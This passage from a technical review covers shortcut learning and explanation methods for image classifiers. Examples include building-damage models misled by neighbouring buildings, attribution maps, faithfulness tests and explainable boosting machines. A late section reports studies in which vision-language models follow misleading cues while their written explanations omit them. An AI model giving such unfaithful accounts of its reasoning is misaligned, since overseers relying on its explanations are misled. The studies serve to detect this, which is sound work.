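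Another remedy is to break the link between animal and scenery before training. Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, cut animals out of photographs from the Serengeti and pasted them onto empty scenes. Adding these composites to the real training photographs improved detection at new locations by 8% (±2%), although results for eight species, including elephants and hippopotamuses, got substantially worse. The empty scenes came from the test locations, so the gain applies to places where someone already has pictures of the background. Such pictures are easy to get from camera traps, because wind often triggers the cameras when no animal is there.

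### Damaged buildings on intact streets

*Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested whether damage classifiers judge the building itself or the street around it. The study used xBD, the dataset on which the Microsoft lab tested HASTE's faster method. xBD pairs images from before and after each disaster and outlines about 850,000 buildings, each given one of four grades on the Joint Damage Scale. The test portion has 53,850 buildings.

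Guo and colleagues ran nine models of different designs, including the winner of xView2, a public competition based on xBD. They scored every model on the same building outlines. They sorted the buildings by how well each one matched its neighbours, the other buildings with centres within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres.

| Group | Definition | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage grade | 43,056 |
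| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 |
| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 |
| Level-discordant | Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same grade | 694 |
| Mixed | None of the above | 2,216 |
| Without neighbours | No other building within 64 pixels | 6,636 |

The models score similarly well on the usual measure, macro-F1, ranging from 0.786 to 0.822, and they grade 94 to 96% of concordant buildings correctly. But they detect only 50 to 68% of isolated damaged buildings, even when any damage grade counts as a detection, and they label 22 to 43% of isolated intact buildings as damaged. The models that detect more of the isolated damaged buildings also tend to mislabel more of the isolated intact ones, so much of their apparent advantage comes from applying the "damaged" label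 more readily.

Averaging the two success rates corrects for that readiness, and the average is between 61% and 67% for all nine models. The xView2 winner has the highest macro-F1 but ranks fifth on this average, while the model with the lowest macro-F1 ranks first.

Isolated damaged buildings make up 1.3% of the test set, so a model that misses half of them loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. Macro-F1 does not reveal the problem either, because it does not distinguish a destroyed house on a destroyed street from one on an intact street.

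### Moving a building without changing it

Isolated damage might be harder to see, so low detection of it does not prove that the models use a shortcut. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of the input, holds the rest fixed and records whether the decision changes. Changing the neighbours directly tests whether they matter, whereas an attribution map might only have suggested that they do.

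They chose 500 damaged buildings with similarly damaged neighbours and 500 intact buildings with intact neighbours. They cut out each building with a four-pixel rim and pasted it onto open ground in another scene, in both the "before" and "after" images. The damaged buildings went to places where all the labelled neighbours were intact, and the intact buildings went to places where all the labelled neighbours had major damage or were destroyed. The building's own pixels stayed the same. A building counted as "called damaged" if the model gave damage of any grade a probability above 0.5.

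In disasters other than floods, the models classified only 11 to 23% of damaged buildings as damaged when Guo and colleagues pasted them among intact ones. The models classified 73 to 87% of intact buildings as damaged when the researchers pasted them among wrecked ones. When the researchers removed the pasted building and left an empty site among the ruins, the models still classified 56 to 89% of the sites as damaged.

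These figures cover seven of the nine models. The abstract and conclusion extend the finding to all nine, but the results table is blank for the two that take building outlines as an input. Those two do have trouble with real isolated buildings, which is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

Pasting can leave a visible seam or a mismatch in lighting, and a model might react to that instead of to the neighbours. However, a seam that resembled damage should make the models label more buildings as damaged, whichever kind of neighbours they were given. Instead, the labels shifted towards the new neighbours in both cases, which is hard to explain by seams alone.

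The percentages still don't estimate how often the models fail in the field. A real isolated ruin has debris around it, which the four-pixel rim mostly cuts off, and up to a quarter of its neighbours may be damaged too. This probably helps explain why the models find at least half of the real ones.

### Floods, and a model without neighbours

A building's surroundings can be legitimate evidence of damage after a flood, because the Joint Damage Scale defines flood damage partly by the water. Under the scale, a building with water around it has minor damage, and one completely surrounded by water or mud has major damage. After an earthquake, the same pixels outside the walls can be a misleading cue. Because of this difference, Guo and colleagues report the relocation results without floods.

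Another model was trained on tight crops, which contain only the building and the four-pixel rim. Removing the surroundings lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 on floods and by 0.01 on other disasters. The tight-crop model passed the relocation test easily. It labelled 90 to 91% of damaged buildings as damaged when they were placed among intact neighbours, and only 4 to 5% of intact buildings as damaged when they were placed among ruins.

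Yet this model still missed 38 to 46% of the isolated buildings that were completely destroyed, six or seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings on destroyed streets. Neighbouring buildings were not in its input, so they cannot have caused these errors. Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is rare in the training data, with 4,742 examples, and may look different from the wide debris of a flattened district.

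Their comparison with an ordinary crop that includes the surroundings supports this second cause. Removing the surroundings raised the share of isolated intact buildings that the model labelled correctly from 75% to 84%, but the share of isolated damaged buildings it detected fell slightly, from 58% to 57%. On real buildings, then, the shortcut accounts for many of the false alarms, but removing it is not enough by itself to help the model detect the damage it misses, so a model can pass a test for one shortcut and still be bad at the task.

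### A repair and what it gains

Cropping out the surroundings also discards useful information, so Guo and colleagues keep the existing model and add two others, which they call experts. One is the tight-crop model. The other also receives the surroundings, but in half of its training examples they come from a different building in the same disaster, while the label remains that of the original building. It is also trained five times as often on buildings whose labels differ from their neighbours' as on other buildings.

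The three models each give a probability p to every damage grade c for a building x. The software multiplies the three probabilities for each grade and chooses the grade with the largest product. Written with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, the choice is

ĉ = argmax_c [log p₁(c | x) + log p₂(c | x) + log p₃(c | x)].

This is called a product of experts. Suppose there are only two labels, and the existing model gives "intact" a probability of 0.90, the swap-trained expert gives it 0.60 and the tight-crop expert gives it 0.03. The product for "intact" is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.016. For "damaged" it is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.97 = 0.039, so the combined prediction is "damaged". A majority vote or an average of the three probabilities would have chosen "intact". The formula lets one confident expert outweigh two less certain models, which is useful only if its confidence is justified.

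The table gives the range across models in the tests by Guo and colleagues, before and after the repair.

| Measure on xBD | Existing models | With the two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.786–0.822 | 0.796–0.825 |
| Isolated damaged buildings detected | 50.4–67.9% | 58.5–65.5% |
| Isolated intact buildings labelled intact | 57.4–77.6% | 68.1–79.9% |
| Damaged buildings still called damaged among intact ones (seven models, no floods) | 11–23% | 42–54% |
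| Intact buildings called damaged among damaged ones (seven models, no floods) | 73–87% | 27–44% |

The improvement is large in the relocation test and modest on real buildings. Errors on isolated buildings, averaged over the damaged and intact groups, fall by 8 to 18%, mostly because there are fewer false alarms. Five models detect more of the isolated damage, one detects the same amount and three detect slightly less. Every repaired model still misses more than a third of the isolated damage.

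Combining any three models tends to raise the overall score, so Guo and colleagues also combined three ordinary ones. Macro-F1 rose by about as much as with the experts, but results on isolated buildings barely changed. This is good evidence that the design of the experts matters, and another case in which a useful change and an irrelevant one had similar effects on the overall score.

The repair needs accurate building outlines and someone to specify the type of disaster. For floods, the software uses the existing model alone, because adding the experts would have lowered macro-F1 for five of the nine models. When the "after" image comes from radar, the experts reduce false alarms, but detection of isolated damage stays at 7 to 11%.

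A model retrained to remove one shortcut can learn another. Guo and colleagues repeated an earlier remedy in which other researchers had pasted single damaged buildings into intact scenes and retrained a model on the composites. The retrained model found 88% of the pasted buildings in test composites but did no better overall on real isolated damaged buildings. It had apparently learned what the composites looked like.

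Neighbourhood is also an unusually convenient shortcut to study, because a program can identify the exceptions from building outlines and labels. Delzer and Bender found that many correction methods need someone to mark the exceptions first, which is often impractical when nobody knows what the shortcut is. Even when the exceptions are marked, a small validation set may contain too few of them to show which correction works best.

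### Who bears the hidden errors

An overall score gives every missed building the same weight, but the classifier is more likely to miss damage that neighbouring buildings don't share. A gas explosion, the edge of a tornado's path or a single missile can destroy one house and leave the rest of the street standing. If the map marks that house as intact, a relief planner has no reason to send anyone. Marking an intact house as destroyed wastes a visit, but the visit will probably reveal the mistake.

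The number of people this affects varies by disaster. In the non-flood events of xBD, 10% of damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings. In İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the February 2023 earthquakes, the figure was 43%. Guo and colleagues ran three of the models there, none of them trained on that disaster. The models found between 1% and 32% of the destroyed buildings before the repair, and between 32% and 42% after it. The town also differed from the training data in other ways, so the shortcut cannot explain all of the poor results, but good scores on xBD gave little indication that the models would do this badly.

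In war, isolated damage is common. The same weakness could also affect the search for targets. If most training images of missile launchers show them inside military compounds, a detector may learn to rely on the compound as well as the launcher. It would then be more likely to mistake a civilian lorry in a compound for a launcher, and to miss a launcher in a farmyard. Guo and colleagues tested only buildings, so their percentages don't show how often vehicle detectors make such errors. But a tester could apply their method to vehicles by pasting the same lorry into a compound and a farmyard and comparing the labels.

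## Explaining a single decision after it is made

Guo and colleagues could design a precise test because they already suspected that damage classifiers rely on neighbouring buildings. An analyst with one puzzling alert usually has no such suspicion and wants to find out what in the image produced it. Post-hoc explanation methods for images are meant to show this, usually with an attribution map, an overlay that colours each part of the image by how much it contributed to the output. Because "contributed" can mean several things, two methods may give different maps of the same decision without either containing an error.

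### Occlusion

The software covers a patch of the image with a plain colour, runs the model again and records how far the score for the chosen class falls:

drop = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered),

where x is the image and f is the class score. It then moves the patch and repeats the process until it has covered the whole image. If the patches overlap, each pixel gets the average drop from all the patches that covered it. An analyst can use the resulting map to see how much the score would fall without a given area.

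Suppose a detector gives a picture of a vehicle in a fenced compound a score of 0.92 for "missile launcher". All the scores in this example are invented.

| Area covered | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Missile tube | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Cab | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Fence | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Bare ground | 0.94 | −0.02 |

The map would colour the fence most strongly, as one would expect from a detector that had learned the compound shortcut.

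Now suppose the compound has a second fence. Covering either fence alone might lower the score by only 0.02, because the other is still visible, while covering both might lower it by 0.45. The map would then show both fences as unimportant. A low value means only that covering that patch alone barely changes the score, so the patch may still influence the decision.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids the repeated runs by using gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a number inside the network changed very slightly. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. The number in each cell, called an activation, measures how strongly a learned pattern appears in that area of the image. Grad-CAM usually uses the last stack before the output.

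For each feature map Aₚ, the software calculates the gradient of the class score Y at every cell and averages over all Z cells to get a weight:

wₚ = (1/Z) Σ ∂Y/∂Aₚ(j, k), summed over all cells (j, k).

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

map(j, k) = max(0, Σ wₚAₚ(j, k)), summed over all feature maps p.

In a hypothetical network with two feature maps weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with activations of 2 and 1 gets a value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A cell with activations of 0 and 3 would get −0.6, and because this is negative, the cell is blank on the map. The map therefore shows roughly where the patterns that support the class appear, but not the evidence against it.

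A heat map built from a network's last grid of features shows only roughly which parts of an image influenced the decision. In a ResNet, a common network design, this grid has four rows and four columns for an image 120 pixels wide. The software stretches the grid to the size of the image, so a smooth glow over a vehicle may come from a single cell that also covers the road beside it.

### Integrated Gradients

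A gradient at one point can be misleading when the model is already confident. In the invented damage model from the previous section, z = 1.39x₁ + 2.94x₂, x₁ describes the roof and x₂ the neighbouring buildings. For a torn roof on a damaged street, both features are +1 and the confidence in "damaged" is 0.987. The confidence curve is almost flat there, so the gradient of the confidence with respect to x₂ is only 0.04, even though x₂ has the larger weight.

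Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input x′, chosen to represent missing evidence, and moves in small steps to the real input x. It adds up the gradients on the way:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. With both features at 0 as the baseline, the starting confidence is 0.5, and the rise of 0.49 divides into 0.16 for the roof and 0.33 for the street.

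The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an intact roof on the same damaged street, the confidence starts at 0.82, and the method attributes the whole rise of 0.16 to the roof and none to the street, because the street is the same in both inputs. Both calculations are correct, but one compares the house with no information and the other compares it with an intact house next door. For photographs, developers often use a black image as the baseline, and it is harder to say what comparison that makes.

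### Summaries over many images

Thousands of attribution maps are too many for a person to study one at a time, so some methods search for patterns across many images. Delzer and Bender describe two very different ones.

Concept activation vectors test whether a class score responds to a concept chosen by the user. The user supplies images with the concept, such as snow, and images without it. The software records each image's activations in one layer of the network and fits a flat boundary between the two sets. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, v, represents the concept. The sensitivity is the dot product of v and the gradient of the class score with respect to that layer's activations. It estimates how fast the score rises as the activations move in the direction v. All the example images should come from one class, because otherwise v may also represent the animals that live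 in snow.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes an attribution map for every image and groups similar maps, without requiring a named concept. A person then looks at each group and works out what its images share. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps for the zeros fell into two groups, one for decisions based on colour and one for decisions based on shape.

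### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drove the model's output. A saliency map that highlights a tank's turret looks convincing because a person would look there too, but that isn't evidence that the map is faithful. Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare it with, so they test faithfulness indirectly.

In a deletion test, the software removes parts of the image, starting with those the map marks most strongly, and records how quickly the class score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster than when the software removes parts at random. The score should also stay high for a long time when the software removes the least marked parts first.

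In a randomisation test, researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and make the map again. A model with random weights has learned nothing about tanks, so if the new map still neatly outlines the tank, the method is probably picking out edges in the picture, whatever the model has learned. If the map changes, the method has met only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model and still be wrong.

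### A comparison on overhead images

Researchers in remote sensing have mostly judged explanations by eye. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) cites a review of about 200 publications in the field, only 16 of which measured the quality of explanations numerically. The paper compares five explanation methods on satellite images from Europe, from China, and from Thailand, Indonesia and India.

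Besides occlusion and Grad-CAM, the researchers tested LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT. LIME hides different combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer until it reaches the pixels. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the image's score and the score for a baseline input.

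Klotz and colleagues scored the maps with ten measures of five kinds, then tested the measures by adding noise to the images or to the model's weights. A reliable measure should give similar results when the noise is too weak to change the predicted label, and different results when the label changes. The table shows how well the measures met these requirements, where 1 is ideal.

| Kind of measure | What it checks | Reliability of the two measures |
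|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether the map stays stable when the image barely changes | 0.79, 0.68 |
| Randomisation | Whether the map changes with random weights or another class | 0.68, 0.60 |
| Complexity | Whether the map marks only a few areas | 0.63, 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | Whether deleting marked areas lowers the score | 0.60, 0.56 |
| Localisation | Whether the marked pixels lie on the labelled class | 0.52, 0.51 |

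Grad-CAM had the best average across the measures, though no method came first on every one. Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point. It took 0.12 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for occlusion and 29 for LIME.

These results are weak evidence that any of the maps is correct. Klotz and colleagues also scored a control map of random numbers. It scored better than all five methods on one of the robustness measures in two of the three image collections. On the other robustness measure, the most reliable of the ten measures, it scored better than LIME in all three collections. One of the faithfulness measures separated real maps from random ones much better: real maps scored 0.53 to 0.81 and random ones 0.37 to 0.44. Klotz and colleagues advise caution with faithfulness measures and prefer robustness and randomisation, but they acknowledge that a reliable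 measure is not necessarily valid.

### Why methods for photographs transfer poorly

Most of these methods come from work on everyday photographs, in which a distinctive object stands against a background. In an overhead image, farmland may fill most of the frame, so covering one field leaves plenty of others, and even a faithful map can do badly in a deletion test. In one image, Klotz and colleagues deleted the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM had marked most strongly, and the score for farmland was still 0.98. After they had deleted 90%, it was 0.31.

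The fill colour can also distort the result. In another image, a black patch over part of the farmland raised the farmland score from 0.90 to 0.99. Black rectangles are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output for them is unpredictable. Many satellites also record light that people cannot see, and a value of zero, the equivalent of black, has no physical meaning in a thermal band. On the European images, the reliability of one deletion test rose from 0.61 to 0.75 when the researchers used the mean value instead of black and removed the least marked areas first instead of the most marked.

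LRP divides a fixed total of relevance among the pixels, so a class that covers a large area gets little per pixel. In an image where farmland and urban land had similar scores, the highest value per pixel was 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for urban land. Someone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the model had little evidence for farmland. Localisation measures fail completely when one class fills the image, because every map then falls entirely within that class.

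Grad-CAM has difficulty with images that contain several objects of the same kind. It averages the gradients over the whole grid, which hides how each aircraft affects the score. Klotz and colleagues cite an image of five aircraft in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one.

All the networks in the study labelled whole scenes. Searching for one vehicle in a desert is more like the photographic case, so repeated evidence may matter less. Black patches and groups of vehicles would still cause the same problems.

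### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial cues in training data, confirmed that their models relied on them, and tested attribution maps, concept activation methods and rankings of training images. These methods were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was something like a blurred background instead of a visible object. Attribution maps could also suggest that a model relied on a spurious cue when it did not, which might lead a developer to reject a sound model.

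*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents the more hopeful view that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. This line of research compares explanations from models that use a shortcut with those from models that do not. A measurable difference shows that the explanations contain useful information, but someone with only one model still has to notice that information without the comparison.

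Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, try to make such information easier to notice with segment attribution tables. A segmentation program outlines and names the parts of each image, such as eyes, mane and hooves. For each part, the software calculates the mean attribution,

ā = (1/Z) Σ A(j, k), summed over the part's Z pixels,

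where A is the attribution map. It then averages the results for parts with the same name across all the images. A watermark therefore counts as one feature whichever corner it is in, whereas SpRAy might put each corner in a separate group.

Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to some of the zebra images. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra training images had one. Accuracy was similar on test images with and without watermarks until that share passed 25%, so the tables showed the problem earlier than the accuracy figures did. But Hinns and Martens had told the segmentation program to look for watermarks, and someone who had not thought of them would have had no row for them in the table. The test images also seem to have had watermarks only on zebras. Adding them to horse images would have tested more directly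 whether the networks relied on them.

Another of their experiments used photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing. The training images linked each action to a typical setting. They made six tables covering two networks, one trained on more varied images, and the person was the most important part in only one table. A user could find that suspicious without having a particular shortcut in mind.

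SpRAy needs no list of parts, but Delzer and Bender found it hard to use. They tested it on five image collections, mostly with shortcuts that matched the label in 98% of cases for at least one class. It sorted the images almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was a faint or bold watermark on portraits, only 20% of its labels in one small group were correct. When the shortcut was the person's gender in a hair-colour task, the researchers could not get usable groups. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew most of the groups by hand, already knowing what they were looking for.

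SpRAy also found patterns that nobody had planted. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared in only one class, and it grouped portraits by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these patterns as distractions from the shortcuts they were studying, and they had no labels to test them. But an unexpected black bar is the kind of lead the method should give someone auditing a real model.

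They also compared five ways of correcting a model, and counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best average accuracy in six of nine cases. This method edits each training image just enough to change the model's label, and an expert decides whether the true label has changed as well. If not, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. In one version of the background-brightness task, this raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut from 51.1% to 94.5%. In one version of the tissue task, it brought no improvement. The expert in these experiments was another model, trained on balanced data that a developer with this problem would not normally have.

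### Written reasons from vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Such a model can label a vehicle as a launcher and give as its reason the long tube above the cab. A written reason is easier to read than a coloured overlay, but it may be plausible and still have little to do with what caused the model's answer.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) treat a model's written explanation as a hypothesis to test in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. Their software picks out the visual concepts in the explanation, edits the image to change them and checks how the answer and explanation change. If a model cites a tube as its reason for answering "launcher" and gives the same answer after the tube is removed, the tube was probably not essential. They found substantial gaps between explanations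 and test results across 120 examples and several models.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with eight models and more than 5,000 pairs of images. The images in each pair are the same except that an editing program removed one object from one of them. The researchers measured how much this changed the model's answer probabilities by adding the absolute differences and halving the total. For example, if the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the change is 0.4. They then checked whether explanations mentioned the object more often when removing it changed the probabilities more.

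Some explanations omitted an object whose removal had a large effect on the model's answer, and others mentioned one that hardly mattered. Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the measured effects better than reasoning they wrote beforehand. This is surprising, because text written after the answer cannot have influenced it. An explanation can therefore name the right evidence without recording how the model reached its answer. In a manual check of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in about 88%, so some of the mismatches may come from faulty edits.

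A model can also mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colours of shapes and added cues that pointed to a wrong answer. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures that it had described correctly without cues. With misleading marks in the image, it chose the wrong answer they pointed to 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When the researchers added a misleading written hint, it chose the wrong answer 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither cue. Someone reading the explanations might have thought the model had become more trustworthy, although it was wrong more often.

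Even the 49 explanations that mentioned a cue were often incomplete. Of these, 35 mentioned only the written hint and eight mentioned the marks in the image. Asking models to describe the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues did not reliably help. Errors of this kind increased in seven of 12 comparisons of models and tasks and decreased in three. The main results come from four small open models and cues that openly recommended an answer, so they may not apply to larger models or subtler cues, such as a fence around a vehicle. None of these three studies used overhead images.

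### What a map and a counterfactual test can establish

An attribution map shows only which pixels in one image scored as most important under a particular method and settings. In the launcher example, the map highlights the fence, but that area also contains posts, shadows and the edge of a road, and the map cannot show which of these influenced the classifier. Attribution maps are mainly useful for suggesting features that nobody had thought to test.

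A counterfactual test supports a claim about cause. If the score falls when a tester edits out only the fence, the fence was affecting that decision. Repeating the edit on many images shows how often this happens, as the relocation test did for damaged buildings. The tester still has to choose which feature to edit, and if a second fence remains in the image, a small change in the score does not rule out that fences affect the decision. A poor edit can also change the score by itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports a check for this, in which running images through the editing program without removing anything changed the answers less than removing an object did.

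Occlusion is a counterfactual test that makes a crude edit, covering part of the image. If an occlusion map highlights a fence, a tester can repeat the test more carefully by replacing the fence with realistic ground in a few hundred images. If the scores fall, the detector relies on fences. The number of launchers it misses as a result depends on how many stand outside fenced compounds, which neither the map nor the edited images can show.

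## Models that can be read directly, and whether testing alone is enough

Some models don't need post-hoc methods to estimate what they did, because a person can follow the whole calculation from input to label. The logistic regression described earlier comes close, since it gives each feature one weight. Having only one weight per feature also makes it rigid. If cold cloud raises the score for "storm", colder cloud must always raise it further, and at the same rate.

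### The explainable boosting machine

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) replaces each weight with a curve. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the method, gives the formula, here with its optional terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For a yes-or-no label, E[y] is the probability p of "yes" and g(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for feature xᵢ, and fᵢⱼ covers cases where the effect of one feature depends on another.

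Each curve is really a lookup table, with one score for each range of the feature's values. Suppose a cloud pixel gets 0.3 for brightness, 1.2 for texture, 2.1 for temperature and −0.1 for all the pairs together, and the constant is −3.0. The total is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, so the label is "yes". If someone changes the texture entry from 1.2 to 0.4, the total falls to −0.3, the probability to 0.43, and the label becomes "no". (These numbers are invented.)

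Training fills in the tables by correcting errors. For every example, the software computes y − p, the gap between the true label (1 or 0) and the current predicted probability. It takes one feature and slightly raises the scores in ranges where the gaps are mostly positive and lowers them where the gaps are mostly negative. It then does the same for the next feature and keeps cycling through the features. The steps are small so that the order of the features hardly matters. When the cycling ends, the software looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error.

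A curve shows a feature's values on the horizontal axis and their scores on the vertical axis. A heat map shows the scores for a pair of features, with one feature on each axis. For a single image, the software can also colour each pixel by the score one term gave it. The result looks like an attribution map, but it shows scores that the model actually added up.

### Finding overshooting storm tops

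An overshooting top is a dome of cloud that a strong updraught pushes above the anvil, the flat, spreading top of a thunderstorm. Forecasters look for these domes because they often accompany hail, tornadoes and damaging winds. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) trained an EBM to find them in images from the US weather satellite GOES-16.

A person recognises an overshooting top because it is colder than the anvil around it, has a bumpy surface and is usually bright. The researchers turned each clue into one number per pixel, with pixels 2 km wide. For temperature they used the satellite's infrared reading unchanged. For brightness they averaged blocks of 9 × 9 pixels in the sharper visible image, which blurs out the texture. Texture took more work. They cut the visible image into overlapping tiles of 8 × 8 pixels and computed

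contrast = Σ p(i, j)(i − j)²,

where p(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels i and j. If half the pairs match and half differ by 10 levels, the contrast is 50. They put the result on a scale from 0 to 1 and set it to zero wherever the temperature was above 250 K (−23 °C), because such cloud is too warm to be an overshooting top.

The researchers had no labels for overshooting tops, which are laborious to mark by hand, so they used existing convection labels derived from radar and other observations. Convection, the rising air that drives a storm, covers a larger area than overshooting tops do. The training scenes came from the summers of 2021 and 2022, the scenes that guided the editing from 2023, and the test scenes from 2024.

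### What the curves showed, and what the scientists changed

The brightness curve had an odd spike among the dark values. The curve showed exactly how the model scored dark pixels, but Mitchell and colleagues had to go back to the images to learn what those pixels were. They first thought the model had associated the shadows of overshooting tops with the tops themselves, but the images showed small low clouds and other dark areas. Those brightness values never occurred inside an anvil in the training scenes they examined, so the researchers flattened the spike to the lowest score on the curve.

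The texture curve gave a positive score to every value above zero, so even nearly smooth cloud counted as evidence. The researchers stretched the curve to give the roughest cloud more points, then shifted it down, which gave some low values negative scores. They left the temperature curve and all three pairs unchanged.

One of those pairs shows why it is risky to read a curve by itself. In the brightness curve, darkness is evidence against an overshooting top. But the heat map for brightness and temperature gives high scores to pixels that are both dark and cold, which are often on the shaded side of a dome. In a scene from 17 June 2024, the brightness-temperature term helped the model find tops that were largely in shadow.

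The editing required no retraining. The table compares the two versions on the test scenes. The counts of marked pixels and the last row are calculated from the published numbers of hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections (unmarked pixels without the label).

| Result on 10.7 million test pixels | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked by the model | 28,850 | 63,179 |
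| Marked pixels that carry the convection label | 14,959 | 30,755 |
| Precision | 0.519 | 0.487 |
| Recall | 0.070 | 0.144 |
| Heidke skill score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.119 | 0.216 |
| Share of all pixels labelled correctly | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Recall doubled and precision fell slightly. Much of this change may come from the edited model marking more than twice as many pixels. Lowering the unedited model's threshold would also have raised recall, but Mitchell and colleagues do not report how the two approaches compare. Overall accuracy is uninformative here, because a program that marked nothing would also score 98.0%.

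More seriously, all these figures measure agreement with convection labels. If 100 pixels carry the label and only 30 of them are overshooting tops, a perfect detector of overshooting tops scores 30 hits and 70 misses. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on individual scenes. In one from 5 June 2024, both versions of the model found five clear tops. The edited version also marked three doubtful ones and made two mistakes over cold, smooth cloud. The study shows that scientists can edit a model in a way that makes physical sense, but it does not establish that their edits made the model better at finding overshooting tops.

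A failure on 30 May 2024 better shows the value of a readable model. The model wrongly marked cold U- and V-shaped patterns around the storm tops, and the sharp edge of a plume of high cloud, as overshooting tops. The researchers could see every term, so they could tell that no single curve was at fault. The patterns really were cold, bright and high in contrast, and when the researchers gave those clues less weight, the model missed real tops. They concluded that it needed more information, such as the height of the tropopause (the boundary that overshooting tops break through). With an opaque network, they might have spent weeks retraining on the same inputs.

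### What readability costs in accuracy

Mitchell and colleagues accept that their model is less accurate than more complex ones, but they ran no neural network on the same scenes, so the size of the loss is unknown. One can't take the figure from other studies either. For example, *Automatic detection of overshooting tops and their properties from visible satellite channels* (2025) trained convolutional networks on about 10,000 hand-marked tops over Europe. Those networks used images from a different satellite over a different continent and, most importantly, had labels for the feature they were meant to detect.

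According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), explainable boosting machines (EBMs) compete with leading opaque methods on tables of data, and environmental scientists have used them to anticipate landslides and predict crop yields. EBMs are harder to apply to images. The main difficulty, according to *Automation of Quantum Dot Measurement Analysis via Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), is turning an image into a list of features that the EBM can use. In *Extending Explainable Boosting Machines to Scientific Image Data* (2023), Schug, Yerramreddy and colleagues describe what they believe was the first use of EBMs on images.

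The comparison most favourable to directly readable models comes from physics. In *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, Spielman and Zwolak (2026) sorted images of ultracold atoms into three kinds of disturbance. An EBM had a balanced accuracy (the average of the recalls for the three kinds) of 92.2%, compared with 78.3% for a simple convolutional network. A network designed for such images reached about 87% in its best run, judging by its published recalls.

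The comparison favoured the EBM. Another program had assigned the labels from a set of measurements, such as the depth and width of a dip in the cloud of atoms, and the EBM received those same measurements as its input. It only had to reproduce the rule that linked them to the labels, whereas the networks had to work from pixels. The networks were also untuned. The result shows that a readable model need not be less accurate once someone has found the right measurements, but finding them is most of the work when the task is to identify a camouflaged launcher in a photograph.

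### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for using readable models wherever mistakes have serious consequences, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Some of her premises are stronger than others when applied to images.

She first argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot match it everywhere, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. Someone who relies on an explanation that is right 90% of the time does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. This is a good objection to simple stand-in models and heat maps, but it has less force against a counterfactual test, which runs the original model and measures its response.

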